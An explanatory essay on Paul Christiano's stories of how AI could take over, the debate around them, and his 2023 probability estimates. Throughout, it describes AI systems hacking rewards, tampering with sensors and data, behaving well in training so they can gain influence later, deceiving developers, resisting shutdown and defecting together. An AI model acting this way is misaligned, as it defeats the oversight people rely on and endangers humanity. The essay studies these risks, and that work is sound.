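# Paul Christiano on AI takeover: the failure stories and the probability estimates

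## The 2019 essay: a slow loss of control and a sudden one

Paul Christiano researches AI alignment, the field that tries to get AI systems to do what people intend. He led alignment research at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, from 2017 to 2021, and founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit. In April 2024, the US Commerce Secretary named him Head of AI Safety at the federal US AI Safety Institute, according to the law firm Akin Gump's notice *Commerce Department Announces New Leadership of US AI Safety Institute* (2024). The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, added him to its board in September 2026.

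In *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (2018), Christiano called an AI system aligned with a person if it is trying to do what that person wants. A system can end up misaligned, trying to do something else, because developers don't write a modern AI system's behaviour by hand. They choose a score, and training gradually adjusts the system toward whatever behaviour scores well, regardless of why it scores well.

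The older picture of disaster involves a single AI system. Bostrom, in *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an excerpt from his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, imagined researchers who test a promising AI in a sealed environment, see only good behaviour and release it, after which it strikes once it is strong enough. Christiano (2019), in *What failure looks like*, began by setting aside a similar stereotype, in which one malicious system surprises its makers and quickly wins. He thought failure would probably come after people had already handed much of the world's work to many AI systems, with things going wrong slowly at first and then perhaps all at once.

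### Part I: going out with a whimper

Christiano starts with a voter called Bob. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try different pitches and keep the ones that work, or can build a model that predicts Bob's reactions and search it for the best pitch. Both methods need quick, measurable feedback, which a vote provides. Someone who instead wants to help Bob work out whether he *should* vote for Alice, meaning whether her winning would help create the kind of society he wants, can't learn the answer by repeated trials. They have to understand the situation and reason about it.

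His other examples have the same shape. It is easier to lower reported crime than to prevent crime, and easier to grow someone's wealth on paper than to grow their real control over resources. Institutions already lean toward the measurable goal in each case. Machine learning makes them lean further, because it is trial and error on an enormous scale. At present, people who think and argue about the future they want do a good deal to steer society. Their reasoning need not get any worse for them to lose that role; the rival method only has to get much better. (Replying to a reader beneath the essay, Christiano agreed that a special strength at easily measured goals is not a necessary feature of AI. He was describing what he thought most likely to go wrong.)

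People will try to use the new power by giving it proxies, measurable stand-ins for the things they care about. Profit stands in for value to customers, and reported crime for actual crime. A proxy works well as long as the easiest way to improve the number is to improve the thing it stands for.

Christiano's law enforcement example describes only the start and end of the process. At the start, automated systems reduce complaints and increase people's reported sense of security. By the end, they do so by hiding failures, suppressing complaints, and coercing and manipulating citizens. His general account suggests what could happen in between. Suppose a city uses AI systems to plan its patrols and handle reports from the public, and scores them on the number of complaints and on a survey of how safe residents feel. For some years the scores improve because the streets become safer. Then the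 easy gains run out, and the search for better scores leads to a more tiresome complaints procedure, which also reduces complaints. Somebody notices, and the city adds a penalty for abandoned complaints and starts comparing the figures with hospital records. That works until the search leads to ways around those measures too.

Repairs of this kind would reassure people more than they should, as Christiano explained in an interview with Filan (2021), host of the AI research podcast AXRP. He compared the AI system to an employee who cares only about getting a good performance review. If the employee fools the boss one week and the boss finds out the next, the boss can start judging each week's work by how it looks a month later. This fixes every problem anyone has seen, so the record of repairs always looks excellent, but it doesn't stop tricks that take longer or are more elaborate than any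 on record.

In the city example, the checks multiply until no official can follow them, so the city automates the checking. But an automated auditor also needs a score, perhaps the number of discrepancies it finds or how satisfied officials are with its reports, so the same problem recurs with the auditors. In Christiano's last step, large attempts at reform meet opposition from the systems they are supposed to fix, even if those systems don't conspire. An honest recount of crime would raise reported crime, and training has shaped a great many systems to prevent anything that does so, including a reform bill.

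There is evidence for the start of this chain. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) defines reward hacking as earning a high reward by exploiting weaknesses in the evaluation instead of doing the intended task. Its results with DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error for reward), link that training to substantially higher rates of reward hacking on identical tasks. This is a small-scale example of the gap between proxy and goal. The later steps in the chain concern what whole societies would fail to notice and repair, and a benchmark for individual agents provides little evidence about those.

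Christiano thinks there may never be a day when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong. People really do get richer for a while, and what the AI systems do resembles long-familiar problems such as corporate lobbying or hired agents who put their own interests before their employer's. Thoughtful people can argue in good faith that the purposes the systems are in effect serving are no worse than those of shareholders or corrupt officials. Many ordinary people vaguely sense that something is wrong, but they support reforms that aim at the wrong targets. A country that sharply slows its use of AI falls behind economically and militarily. The statistics that might settle the argument are also suspect, because appearing prosperous is one of the measurable goals the systems pursue.

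The same confusion can affect an individual. For example, an investor might own shares in increasingly profitable companies and try to use the profits to change something in the world, only for his advisers to manipulate him into thinking he has succeeded. In the interview with Filan, Christiano's default picture of failure was a very rich person who gives instructions to subordinates, finds that nothing ever quite happens, and can't work out whom to hold accountable.

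In this version, people need not die, but they lose any real ability to influence where their society is going, and their values become one force among many. That is still an existential risk on the usual definition. Bostrom introduced the term in 2002, and his definition, quoted in Alignment Forum's *Existential risk*, covers outcomes that destroy Earth-originating intelligent life or "permanently and drastically curtail" its potential. Christiano told Filan that he doesn't draw a sharp line here and often thinks about the expected fraction of humanity's potential that is lost. In the comments beneath the essay, he used the looser word "doom", which can mean extinction, lasting loss of control or both, depending on the speaker.

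### Part II: going out with a bang

Part II begins with a point about selection that applies beyond computers. Some patterns tend to expand their own influence. *What failure looks like* gives organisms, corrupt bureaucrats and companies obsessed with growth as examples. Such a pattern can come to dominate the larger system around it unless something competes with it or suppresses it. Christiano gave control of the military as a central example of "influence", by which he meant more than persuasiveness.

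Training is a search over policies, which are rules for choosing an action in a given situation. Once the search reaches policies that understand the world well, it may find one that seeks influence. That policy will score well, because developers deploy the systems that perform well, which makes doing well in training a good way to get influence.

A reader found this circular, and Christiano answered with the example of a competent policy that wants there to be paperclips in the very long run. Such a policy can reason that a good training score will help bring that about, so it scores well and the training process keeps it. A policy that wants to do its job well may get the same score, and the training process selects only on the score. Christiano told another reader that he worried mainly about influence-seeking that emerges inside a system through selection, without anyone having asked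 for it, and less about someone specifying a goal for which power turns out to be useful.

Christiano writes in the essay that he does not know how often training would produce an influence-seeking policy. He worries because a wide variety of goals would lead a capable system to seek influence, which helps with nearly anything, while the goal its developers intended is a narrow target. His reason for reassurance is that training gradually modifies successful policies rather than picking them at random, so it may arrive at one that roughly does the right thing while the system is still too unsophisticated for influence-seeking to earn a good score.

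He then qualifies this reassurance. If the system becomes sophisticated while its conception of the goal is still imperfect, a slight increase in influence-seeking is from then on just as good a modification as a slight improvement in that conception. He finds it "very plausible" that influence-seeking would appear by default, and possible, though less likely, that developers would get it almost every time even if they made a concerted effort to avoid it.

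The counting argument is weak on its own, because the number of possible goals of a given kind is poor evidence about which goals a gradual process will reach. Much depends on whether a system learns its task properly before or after it becomes able to behave well in training just to serve some other goal.

If developers respond by giving more responsibility to systems that seem nice and straightforward, seeming that way becomes the best strategy for gaining influence. A careless test makes this worse because it rewards whichever system games it best. In the interview with Filan, Christiano describes an AI system that runs a warehouse's logistics and sends delivery-time data to a data centre, where developers later use it for training. One week the system tampers with the data. The developers find out and add the episode to the training set as an example of bad behaviour. The system could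 learn to stop tampering and get the deliveries right, or it could learn to tamper only in ways that will never earn it a bad mark. Both lessons fit the new example, so the data doesn't distinguish between them.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) gives researchers at least one way to distinguish such motives. It considers a similar ambiguity, in which a model comes to believe that its grader rewards a certain coding style and begins to write in that style. The model may be seeking the reward, or it may have inferred that the user likes the style too. The researchers therefore instil contrasting beliefs about what the grader rewards and what the user likes, and observe which one the model's behaviour follows. This is a better test than checking whether a system seems nice, but it works only as long as researchers can edit a model's beliefs and know that they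 have succeeded.

Christiano calls efforts to suppress influence-seeking "immune systems", and he argues that they work only while the overseer understands more than the systems it oversees. Without that advantage, influence-seeking systems can avoid detection and might even compromise the safeguards. If AI systems are more sophisticated than people, people will have to automate the safeguards, and if they do that with machine learning, the safeguards come under the same pressure toward influence-seeking. Splitting the work among many interacting agents may help people understand the reasoning that emerges, but it also gives any existing influence-seeking patterns more ways to spread.

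### From small failures to an unrecoverable one

Early on, influence-seeking systems behave well because it helps them gain influence. They make money for their owners and give sensible policy advice. Now and then one fails badly. Christiano imagines an automated corporation that takes the money and runs, and a law enforcement system that starts seizing resources and resisting its own shutdown when someone detects its bad behaviour. He thinks people would generally understand the danger but find it hard to say how big it was, and reducing it could be expensive. They may not respond until they get a clear warning, and if they are good at stopping small failures early, they may never see a medium-sized failure that could serve as one.

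Eventually society depends so heavily on AI that it could not recover from what Christiano calls a correlated automation failure, in which many automated systems stop behaving as intended at about the same time. At that point, an influence-seeking system has more to gain from controlling what comes after the catastrophe than from playing along with existing institutions.

The essay only briefly explains why the systems would all turn on people together. Christiano discussed this at more length in an undated talk, *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, where he compared the situation to a revolt or a coup. A system that acts alone fails, because other systems will stop it or help people stop it. But if each system can expect the rest to act, acting becomes a reasonable strategy for all of them. If the most capable systems share a flaw, they all get the opportunity at once.

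A shock could trigger a sudden loss of control. Christiano's examples are a conflict between states, a natural disaster and a serious cyberattack, any of which would weaken people's ability to respond just when they needed it. In his scenario, a few automated systems fail first. The disturbance grows and exposes other systems to conditions unlike those they trained on, so they start failing too, and frightened people make the situation worse.

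In this account, some systems defect because their incentives have changed, and others just break because the situation is unfamiliar. Christiano doesn't separate the two kinds of failure, and he concedes that the immediate effects may be hard to tell from those of a war or the breakdown of any complex, brittle system. Societies can rebuild after accidents and most wars, but he thinks this failure would leave behind powerful influence-seeking systems that people probably couldn't get rid of.

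The same outcome could come about without a visible catastrophe. As police forces, bureaucracies and armies automate, their leaders' control comes to depend on a complicated system. A military leader might one day issue an order and find that nothing happens. That might cause panic and a strong response, but the response would have to go through the same system, "and at that point the game may be up." Influence-seeking systems could also bring about a bloodless revolution by legal means, or by manipulation and deception.

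### How the parts connect, and what speed does to them

Part II takes place in the world that Part I describes, where society already runs on easily measured goals. Influence-seeking systems gather power in that society, and the "bang" is a rapid shift to one in which people have lost control altogether. The boundary between the two failures is blurry even in individual cases, because a system whose proxy has broken down completely can be hard to tell from one that was never pursuing the proxy.

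Christiano later connected the essay's two parts more closely. In a remark that a reader quoted beneath the essay, he described catastrophic versions of "you get what you measure" as a subset or framing of misaligned power-seeking, which he thought was "the main way the problem is locked in." This fills a gap in Part I, because people who discover that they have been using a bad measure can normally replace it unless something powerful enough prevents them.

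All of this assumes that AI spreads widely before anything goes badly wrong. If progress is too fast for that, Christiano says his expectations start to look more like the caricature he opened with. The basic problems stay the same but play out inside an AI lab instead of across the world. He was scared even of a transition that took several years.

In 2021 he told Filan why he doubted that one system could go from having no noticeable effect to running the world within a month. He expected that when AI systems first matched human researchers at improving AI, progress would not be much faster than with people alone, so the next doubling in productivity would still take months or a year. By then AI would already be among the most important industries in the world, with capable systems in use all over the world. That would allow time for the slow loss of control in Part I, though maybe not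 much. In the comments beneath the essay he accepted that, to an onlooker, the slow phase "could be pretty brief."

His view of how fast AI could progress has since shifted. Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, wrote that within six months of fully automating AI research the field could make more algorithmic progress than it had in nearly a decade, and that he believed this would result in superintelligent systems. By the reasoning of his 2019 essay, that should make the story about a lab somewhat more likely relative to the one about a whole society.

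Christiano hedges more in Part II of the essay than in Part I. In Part II, he says that he doesn't know how common influence-seeking policies will be and that any precise vision of catastrophe is bound to be highly unlikely. In much of Part I, he says without qualification that things will happen, such as that proxies will diverge from what they are meant to measure and that human reasoning will become weaker by comparison. These are forecasts about institutions, and they are no easier to check than the claims in Part II. Both parts describe what happens if people fail to solve alignment. In the comments, Christiano said his median outcome was that people would solve it well enough to avoid catastrophe.

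To describe the outcome, Christiano wrote in the essay that "humans totally lose control." The word "takeover" appears only in the comments on the essay, including one of his replies. The body uses "takeoff" twice, both times for the speed of AI progress. The title of the talk on correlated failure uses "takeover" as his shorthand for total human disempowerment.

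## How the stories were read, and how "takeover" became their name

### The argument beneath the essay

Much of the early argument over *What failure looks like* was about what Christiano had predicted. The researcher Carl Shulman complained in the comments that the wording led people to think no robot army would seize the world. He cited a Vox article by Dylan Matthews, who took the first scenario to mean human irrelevance rather than extinction and took "influence" to mean a talent for persuasion. Shulman's own reading was that any effective army would be robotic by that stage, so AI systems in conflict with people would control military force, and even a united humanity couldn't take it back.

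Christiano agreed that Vox had misread him and that he had described the end state badly. He still didn't want the army to be the focus. He thought failure would come soon after it became possible, and by easier means than winning a clean war. Readers who imagine a war may conclude that unity and stability would solve the problem, when these would only delay failure.

The two differed more over Part I. Christiano thought developers could probably build systems that really avoid killing people, for example by training them to act in ways that lead to videos people rate as acceptable. Even once things had gone badly wrong, the videos would still look fine. Shulman answered by citing Christiano's earlier writing, in which a system trained this way gets good videos by tampering with the camera. Christiano replied that most routes to a corrupted camera pass through stages with hints of corruption,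 which a weaker AI could recognise and mark down. He expected that defence to fail eventually, but late. He also accepted that "a robot takeover" would follow the slow phase, perhaps about a year later in calendar time.

Shulman doubted that a middle outcome could last. He thought people with fairly well aligned AI would immediately use it to make better aligned AI and undo most of the damage. If people had lost the power to undo it, they would go on to lose nearly everything. He did allow for a patchwork in which AI systems take over the United States and China while Japan's robot army still obeys people. Another commenter pointed out that a partly aligned system may aim at the wrong thing when asked to work on alignment, so Shulman's plan needs people who can check its answers, an ability that people increasingly lack in the world Part I describes.

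Wei Dai, another commenter, thought the risks were too varied for a single story. He offered other stories, including one where propaganda leaves everyone "effectively insane" and one where AI-run companies merge until a single system controls a whole economy. Christiano thought the mergers would make his own scenario worse, and he considered the propaganda a problem separate from alignment. Wei Dai still worried that a vivid story would stick in readers' minds and crowd out the other risks.

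Richard Ngo, who writes about AI risk, argued against the "bang" scenario. He said the most influential systems would also have the most to lose from a catastrophe, so they would have reason to police one another. He compared the scenario to every world leader launching a coup on the same day, which is possible and might leave societies unable to recover, but isn't therefore likely. Wei Dai pointed to China's warlord era, when many commanders seized power at around the same time without any strong agreement between them. Ngo later returned to the essay, found it unclear whether control of armies or of basic infrastructure would make the failure permanent, and judged the scenario less likely than he had before.

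Another misreading was that the systems in Part I are narrow, passive tools. A critic who read it that way asked how a police system trained on simple metrics could suppress the surveys that would expose it. That would take long-range planning, which sounds like the general, goal-directed AI of Part II. Christiano answered that he had said nothing about narrowness or agency. The systems in both parts understand what they are doing, while people work by trial and error, choosing systems by their results without understanding them. His answer rules out the most natural way to distinguish the two parts, and it makes Part I easier to believe and harder to explain as an accident of bad software.

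### From stories to survey answers

Clarke (2020), in *Clarifying “What failure looks like”*, listed five mechanisms that might lock in the Part I scenario. Three develop points from the essay: the disadvantage of falling behind, honest doubt about whether anything is wrong, and resistance from the systems themselves. Clarke added regulatory capture, in which the people who profit from the systems lobby against limits, and dependency, in which society can't run without the systems because people have stopped learning the skills to replace them.

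Clarke's closest historical parallel was the colonisation of New Zealand. Individual Māori tribes had reason to trade land for guns and tools, since tribes without guns suffered terribly in the Musket Wars, but together they lost the country. In 1848, the British bought over 30% of New Zealand for around NZ$225,000 in today's money, and once they were established they turned to confiscation and war. The parallel shows how a series of reasonable bargains can end in lasting loss of control. But the British had their own aims from the start, and whether the AI systems would is disputed. Clarke called his precedents far from decisive.

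He was also unsure how bad the locked-in world would be. He considered outcomes ranging from slow extinction to a world better than today's in which people had still squandered some of what they could have had. He thought Christiano had in mind a world that is better than today's but where human values are only one force among many.

For *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (2021), Clarke, Carlier and Schuett wrote to 135 researchers at AI safety and governance organisations in August 2020, and 75 replied. They asked respondents to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, and to divide the probability among five scenarios and "other". Two of the scenarios were the two parts of Christiano's essay, and the other three were a single hostile superintelligence, a war between humans made worse by AI, and deliberate misuse.

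On average, respondents gave 18% to Part I, 16% to Part II and 16% to the single superintelligence. The median respondent put half the total on these three combined. Opinions were scattered, and every scenario got 70% or more from at least one respondent. The median respondent rated their own confidence at 2 on a scale from 0 to 6.

Respondents were told to assume that AI had caused a catastrophe, so these percentages are shares of that risk. Someone who thought such a catastrophe had a 10% chance and gave Part I an 18% share would put its overall probability at 1.8%. The 18% also covers only cases where Part I occurred without Part II or the superintelligence scenario, as Clarke and colleagues had instructed. Christiano had set Part II in the world that Part I describes, so a respondent who fully agreed with him might have given Part I a very low share.

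Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, instead estimated the chance of catastrophe itself. He broke the argument into six steps, gave each a probability assuming the earlier steps held, and multiplied them to get about 5% by 2070, which he later raised to more than 10%. In the last two steps, he gave a 40% chance that misaligned systems would disempower roughly all of humanity if they sought power in damaging ways, and a 95% chance that this would be an existential catastrophe. He therefore estimated the chance of people losing power separately from how bad that would be.

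### Two more stories in 2021

Christiano returned to the slow failure in *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (2021). "Outer" alignment concerns whether the training objective rewards what people really want, and "inner" alignment concerns whether the system ends up pursuing that objective. In this story the inner problem turns out to be small. The systems try to make the world look good by human judgement, which is what their training rewarded.

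A factory colludes with the auditors who value its output to produce an excellent quarterly report with no revenue behind it. People patch each trick as they find it, until it is easier for AI systems to control what reaches the sensors than to improve what the sensors measure. Because people might interfere, the systems kill them or take away all their power.

That ending is the main addition. In 2019, Part I left people alive but marginal, and only the influence-seekers in Part II went further. In the new story, systems pursuing ordinary measurable goals reach that ending on their own. Christiano didn't offer this as his forecast. The story makes alignment harder, society more competent and the outcome worse than he expected, and he placed it at roughly the 10th to 20th percentile on each count. He also thought it somewhat unlikely that all the machines' goals would be natural extensions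 of their training.

In *Distinguishing AI takeover scenarios* (2021), Clarke and Martin attributed the difference between the two endings to how much the systems' measures cover. If the measures are rich enough, AI systems can't harm people without the harm showing up in the scores, so they may leave some people alone. They guessed that this had a 50% chance of happening in Part I. With poorer measures, fooling the sensors takes less skill, and the point of no return comes sooner.

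Christiano had written his story months earlier and posted it after reading Andrew Critch's *What multipolar failure looks like* (2021), which attributes failure to a different cause, competition between companies. In Critch's "Production Web", companies automate until machines trained to maximise output run whole industries. The machines eventually use up things that people need and machines don't, such as drinking water and breathable air. A company that holds back loses to one that doesn't. Critch doubted that aligning each system separately would be enough to prevent this outcome.

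Christiano replied that every machine in his own story was misaligned, and that none had been trying to help people and failed because of how the machines interacted. This is their main disagreement. An AI manager that truly served its owners would tell them that the air was running out. But solving alignment in Christiano's sense doesn't settle whether the owners of a thousand rival companies could then agree to stop.

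### Who called it takeover

"Takeover" was in use well before Christiano adopted it. Bostrom's 2014 book outlines an "AI takeover scenario" in which a system prepares in secret and then acts openly. In the comments on *What failure looks like*, Daniel Kokotajlo used "takeover" for the last stage of Bostrom's story and argued that Christiano's Part II matched that story stage by stage. Shulman wrote about "local AI takeovers" in the same comments. In his reply to Shulman, Christiano used "robot takeover" to mean only the physical seizure of power.

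Clarke and Martin then used "AI takeover" as the name for a class of scenarios in which AI systems with goals undesirable by human standards make the most consequential decisions about the future. They classified seven such stories by speed, the number of AI systems involved and what had gone wrong with the systems' goals. The seven included both parts of Christiano's essay and his 2021 story. Christiano had given them feedback, but they devised the classification themselves.

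Two essays in 2022 made the idea more concrete. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Holden Karnofsky argued that AI systems wouldn't need to be cleverer than people to win a conflict with them, because the computing power used to train the first human-level system could then run hundreds of millions of copies of it. Ajeya Cotra used the word "takeover" in the title of her essay, *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover*. She imagined a model called Alex that understands how its developers train and judge it. While people are in control, Alex earns the most reward by always appearing safe and by deceiving its developers where their judgement is poor. It loses that reason to behave well once it no longer needs their approval. Cotra claimed that takeover was the default result of a particular way of building AI, not just a possible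 one.

In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, also from 2022, Christiano answered the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who is far more pessimistic. He agreed there was a good chance that powerful AI systems would deliberately and irreversibly disempower humanity. The shorter name "takeover" came with Christiano's talk *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, which the research organisation FAR.AI dates to 26 February 2023.

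In the talk, Christiano used "takeover" for both of the essay's mechanisms. In the first, a system that pursues its measured reward might help to disempower people because nobody could then correct the measurements. In the second, the paperclip policy behaves well in training for the sake of an unrelated goal. He thought both were plausible, at "tens of percent rather than, like, very likely", and expected clear experimental evidence in advance if they were real.

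Christiano separated the ability to take over from the wish to do so. Even in his optimistic futures, AI systems become able to overpower humanity by acting together, but they don't want to. A listener asked whether AI systems might take over a single country first, say North Korea. Christiano thought this unlikely but said it could be a valuable warning, provided developers didn't simply train against it, which, as with the warehouse system, might teach AI systems to attempt only something bigger.

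By early 2023, Christiano had supplied two of the best-known stories and an account of why many systems might turn against humans at the same time. Bostrom had used the term "takeover" before him, and Clarke and Martin had already applied it to Christiano's stories as a group. When the philosopher Adam Bales introduces the idea in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, he cites Carlsmith's and Cotra's work rather than Christiano's.

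### Whether the slow story is a takeover

Part I counts as a takeover under Clarke and Martin's definition, which depends only on who ends up making the decisions. Bales defines the term more narrowly, as AI systems actively seizing power. He treats a world too complex for people to understand and shape as a different form of disempowerment, and much of Part I seems to describe such a world.

The best case for including Part I starts from Clarke's five mechanisms. A critic argued that only one of them could make the loss permanent. Incentives and confusion delay repairs, but for no obvious reason would they do so for centuries. Captured regulators are a problem of bad owners. Dependence on AI doesn't stop people from replacing bad AI with better AI, as when YouTube changed a recommendation system that chased clicks. The fifth mechanism is AI systems resisting correction, which is already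 a way of seeking power. Christiano replied to this argument by calling misaligned power-seeking the main way the problem gets locked in. On that view, the failure in Part I either gets repaired or ends in a takeover.

Jan Kulveit and colleagues rejected that choice in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They argued that people could permanently lose their influence without any AI system scheming to take it. Economies, states and cultures have served human interests partly because they needed human workers, taxpayers, soldiers and audiences. As AI replaces people in those roles, votes, consumer choices and the threat of withdrawing cooperation lose force. A government that draws its revenue from automated industry has less reason to listen to its citizens, regardless of its AI systems' goals.

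In the YouTube example, the company could fix its system because it still controlled it and had reasons to care what users and advertisers thought. Kulveit and colleagues describe a future in which ordinary people have lost that kind of leverage, so somebody may be able to make the repair but have no reason to. Shulman's 2019 objection applies to their argument too. If the AI systems are aligned with the people they serve, those people can ask for help protecting their position while they still have one. But if the systems faithfully serve only a few owners or officials, most people could lose their influence permanently while every AI system does as it is told. Christiano's definition would count those systems as aligned, so the result would be disempowerment without AI takeover.

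## The 2023 estimates: takeover, mass death and a ruined future counted separately

On the Bankless podcast in April 2023, Christiano gave two estimates that people soon mixed up. In the episode, Adams and Hoffman's *How to Solve AI Alignment with Paul Christiano* (2023), he put the chance of an AI takeover that leaves many or most people dead at 10–20%, and the overall chance of "doom" soon after human-level AI at about 50-50.

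Bove's Fortune article, *OpenAI's former top safety researcher says there's a '10 to 20% chance'* (2023), quoted both the 10–20% and the 50% figures but put the lower one in the headline. TechRadar put the 50% in its headline. The podcast's announcement, Hoffman's *Why you need to listen to our conversation with Paul Christiano*, gave only the 10–20%, as the chance that misalignment ends in catastrophe.

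Christiano published *My views on “doom”* (2023) within days. He told a reader that he wrote it largely because people had misinterpreted numbers he gave on a podcast. The confusion extended beyond journalists. Another reader, who put the risk of a ruined future at 80–90%, had thought Christiano's figure was closer to 20% than to 50%.

### An earlier unit: lost value

Before 2023, Christiano often stated the risk as a share of the future's value. In August 2019, in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, he put alignment at "10% doominess", which he explained as failing to align AI making the future 10% worse in expectation. That could mean a 10% chance of losing everything or a 20% chance of losing half, and it doesn't specify how many people would die. The figure covered only misalignment, not the other risks from AI, and he called it "kind of a random number".

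His estimate wasn't higher because he saw several ways to escape, which he called saving throws. There might be no serious problem, although he gave two-to-one odds that there was one. Ordinary effort might fix it, or researchers might solve it on paper in advance. People might also decline to build a system that would destroy what they value. He noted that these chances are correlated, since a society that fails at one through incompetence is more likely to fail at the others.

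Christiano also argued that very few things can be this bad. A hundred separate 10% losses would leave 0.9^100 of the future's value, or about one part in 38,000. One commenter on Rohin Shah's summary of the interview objected that this argument is about where value lies, not what is probable. If you are falling from a 90-storey building, most of your expected utility is in the worlds where somebody has put up a net, but you will probably still hit the ground. A defender replied that it makes sense to plan for the worlds that can survive. That may be a good way to choose what to work on, but it doesn't make disaster less likely.

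In 2021, he told Filan that failure to align AI made the future perhaps 10% or 20% worse in expectation, which already allowed for the chance that people succeed. Complete failure would make it close to 100% worse, though he thought even that was probably not quite as bad as a barren Earth.

### Two distinctions and three totals

In the 2023 post, Christiano instead gave probabilities for particular events. He began with two distinctions that he thought people often missed. The first is between dying and having a bad future, because AI systems could take over without killing everyone. The second is between dying from AI and dying soon afterwards from something else in a world that AI has sped up.

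Christiano had explained the second distinction to Filan using nuclear war. If AI packs centuries of change into a few years, a war that might have been centuries away could arrive almost at once. It would look to people as if crazy AI had started it. For the AI systems, many generations of change would have passed, and the war would be one of many coordination problems they had faced. He compared this to asking whether a nuclear war counts as a failure of the industrial revolution. He thought it was reasonable to count it that way, but then a great many risks become AI risks.

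*Graphical Representations of Paul Christiano's Doom Model* (Young, 2023) reproduces the post's estimates with diagrams of how they fit together. "Powerful AI" here means AI capable enough to make human labour obsolete.

| Outcome | Total | How the total breaks down |
|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | 22% | 15% by AI systems that humans build; 7% by smarter AI that those systems go on to build |
| Most humans die within ten years of powerful AI | 20% | 11% because of a takeover; 9% for other reasons, such as more destructive war or terrorism |
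| Humanity irreversibly ruins its future within ten years of powerful AI | 46% | 22% takeover; 9% deaths without a takeover; 15% other ways of ruining it |

The 15% is for takeover by AI that humans build, at any time before human thinking is basically obsolete as labour. The 7% covers cases where the first powerful systems don't take over but their successors do. In 2019 Christiano told AI Impacts that he had a narrow conception of the alignment problem. According to the interview's summary, he wanted to leave the next generation of intelligences at least as well placed as humans were when building them. The problem he was working on mostly excludes what that generation then builds.

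The other 15%, in the bottom row, covers people driving themselves crazy, creating a permanent dystopia or making unwise commitments during a period of very fast change. In the interview with Filan, Christiano had worried about how AI would change the way people talk to each other and work out what they want. A society that goes down a bad path may end up content with where it is, with nobody outside to tell it to try again.

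One reader of the post was surprised that this risk was roughly comparable to the risk of takeover, and thought that working on it would be a great opportunity if anyone could find a way to reduce it, since so few people do. Another suggested that this risk would be harder to influence because it comes later, when people already have a huge amount of superhuman AI labour to help them.

### What the arithmetic shows

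The three totals overlap, so adding them together would be a mistake. The 46% counts the takeover deaths only once, as part of the 22%. Dividing all the possibilities into outcomes that don't overlap gives:

- 11%: AI takes over and most people die
- 11%: AI takes over and most people survive
- 9%: most people die without a takeover
- 15%: people ruin the future in some other way
- 54%: none of these happens.

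By these estimates, about half of takeovers kill most people, and 24 percentage points of the 46% chance of a ruined future involve no takeover. The podcast's 10–20% matches the 11% for deadly takeovers, and its 50-50 matches the 46% for a ruined future. Neither podcast figure was the probability of takeover itself, and TechRadar's 50% included many futures in which most people survive.

By "most" humans, Christiano meant more than half, and he said this probability was fairly close to the fraction of humanity he expected to die. One reader pointed out that the 11% covers only deaths within ten years of powerful AI. If later deaths from takeover added 3 points, the share of takeovers that kill most people would be 14 out of 22, or 64%. Christiano answered a similar question by saying that almost all his takeover probability fell within those ten years, and that his views weren't precise enough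 to separate the two. But people could still die later than that after a takeover, so I would treat one half (11 out of 22) as the minimum share.

He also admitted he was imprecise about the 9%. He added it to the ruined futures by assuming that most people dying without a takeover was about as likely as extinction. A war that killed 60% of humanity would count toward the 9%, but the survivors might rebuild.

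The remaining 54% isn't a forecast that things go well, either. A reader of Young's post objected to treating "good" and "irreversibly messed up" as the only possibilities. The reader's example was a future that is terrible for thousands of years but not irreversibly bad, because the immortal dictator whom AI keeps in power might eventually mellow.

Christiano's main reason for expecting so many people to survive a takeover was that AI systems might care about humans a small amount. They might have picked up something like common-sense morality, or have complicated, messy values that include some concern for people. He also mentioned acausal trade, in which agents who can't communicate still cooperate by reasoning about what the other would do. He hadn't thought deeply about the question, because a world run by AI systems that care little about humans seemed bad to him whether the chance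 that everyone dies was 10%, 50% or 90%.

Separate totals can also reveal disagreements that a single doom figure would hide. One reader compared Christiano's estimates with those of Vitalik Buterin, the co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, who had put doom at about 12% and extinction by 2050 at 9% or more. Extinction within a few decades therefore makes up at least three-quarters of Buterin's doom figure. It makes up at most 43% of Christiano's higher figure (20 out of 46), even if every case where most people die counts as extinction.

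### What if nobody tried to prevent it?

Christiano's all-things-considered estimates already allow for people's efforts to avoid the outcome, so a low number could mean either that the problem is easy or that people will work hard on it. To separate these, one commenter put the risk at 95% or more if governance of AI is absent or mostly ineffective. The commenter thought it was somewhat easier to build a very powerful AI than to align one, and was much less sure how well society would respond.

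Christiano said he might give a 50% chance of takeover by AI that humans build if nobody makes any effort to avoid it, compared with his 15% estimate given realistic efforts. He had first compared the 50% with his 22% estimate for takeover, then corrected himself. On these numbers, prevention removes more than two-thirds of the risk. If the lack of effort continued indefinitely, he thought takeover was maybe 80–90% likely, provided nothing else went wrong first.

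He didn't think "no effort" was a fully coherent idea, though. It is hard to separate government regulation from voluntary measures, and he thought companies might fix the problem just because they wanted to make a good product, or because their staff were modestly concerned. In his hypothetical, developers still sold AI to police forces and armies, but governments did not pass many new laws against AI.

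A comment beneath Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) explains the difficulty by comparing AI with asteroids and climate change. You can estimate the risk from asteroids without considering human action, since they arrive whether or not anybody acts. Climate change is harder because people cause it, but you can still describe business as usual without mitigation. With AI, business as usual includes making a system do what its user wants, so taking out all the safety work would also take out much of what makes the product worth buying.

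The commenter's 95% and Christiano's 50% turned out to rest on different assumptions. The commenter assumed that whatever measures people tried were insufficient, given how hard the problem proved to be. Disaster is close to certain by definition on that assumption, and the commenter thought only a very big miracle would prevent it. Christiano assumed that nobody tried to address the problem, so his estimate allowed for the possibility that no effort was needed.

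People still disagreed about how likely takeover was. Christiano said he had very little idea how real a problem it would be, and had little sympathy for people who were confident either way. Someone who was sure the problem was real and hard to fix might reasonably double his takeover probabilities, he said, which would bring the total to 44%.

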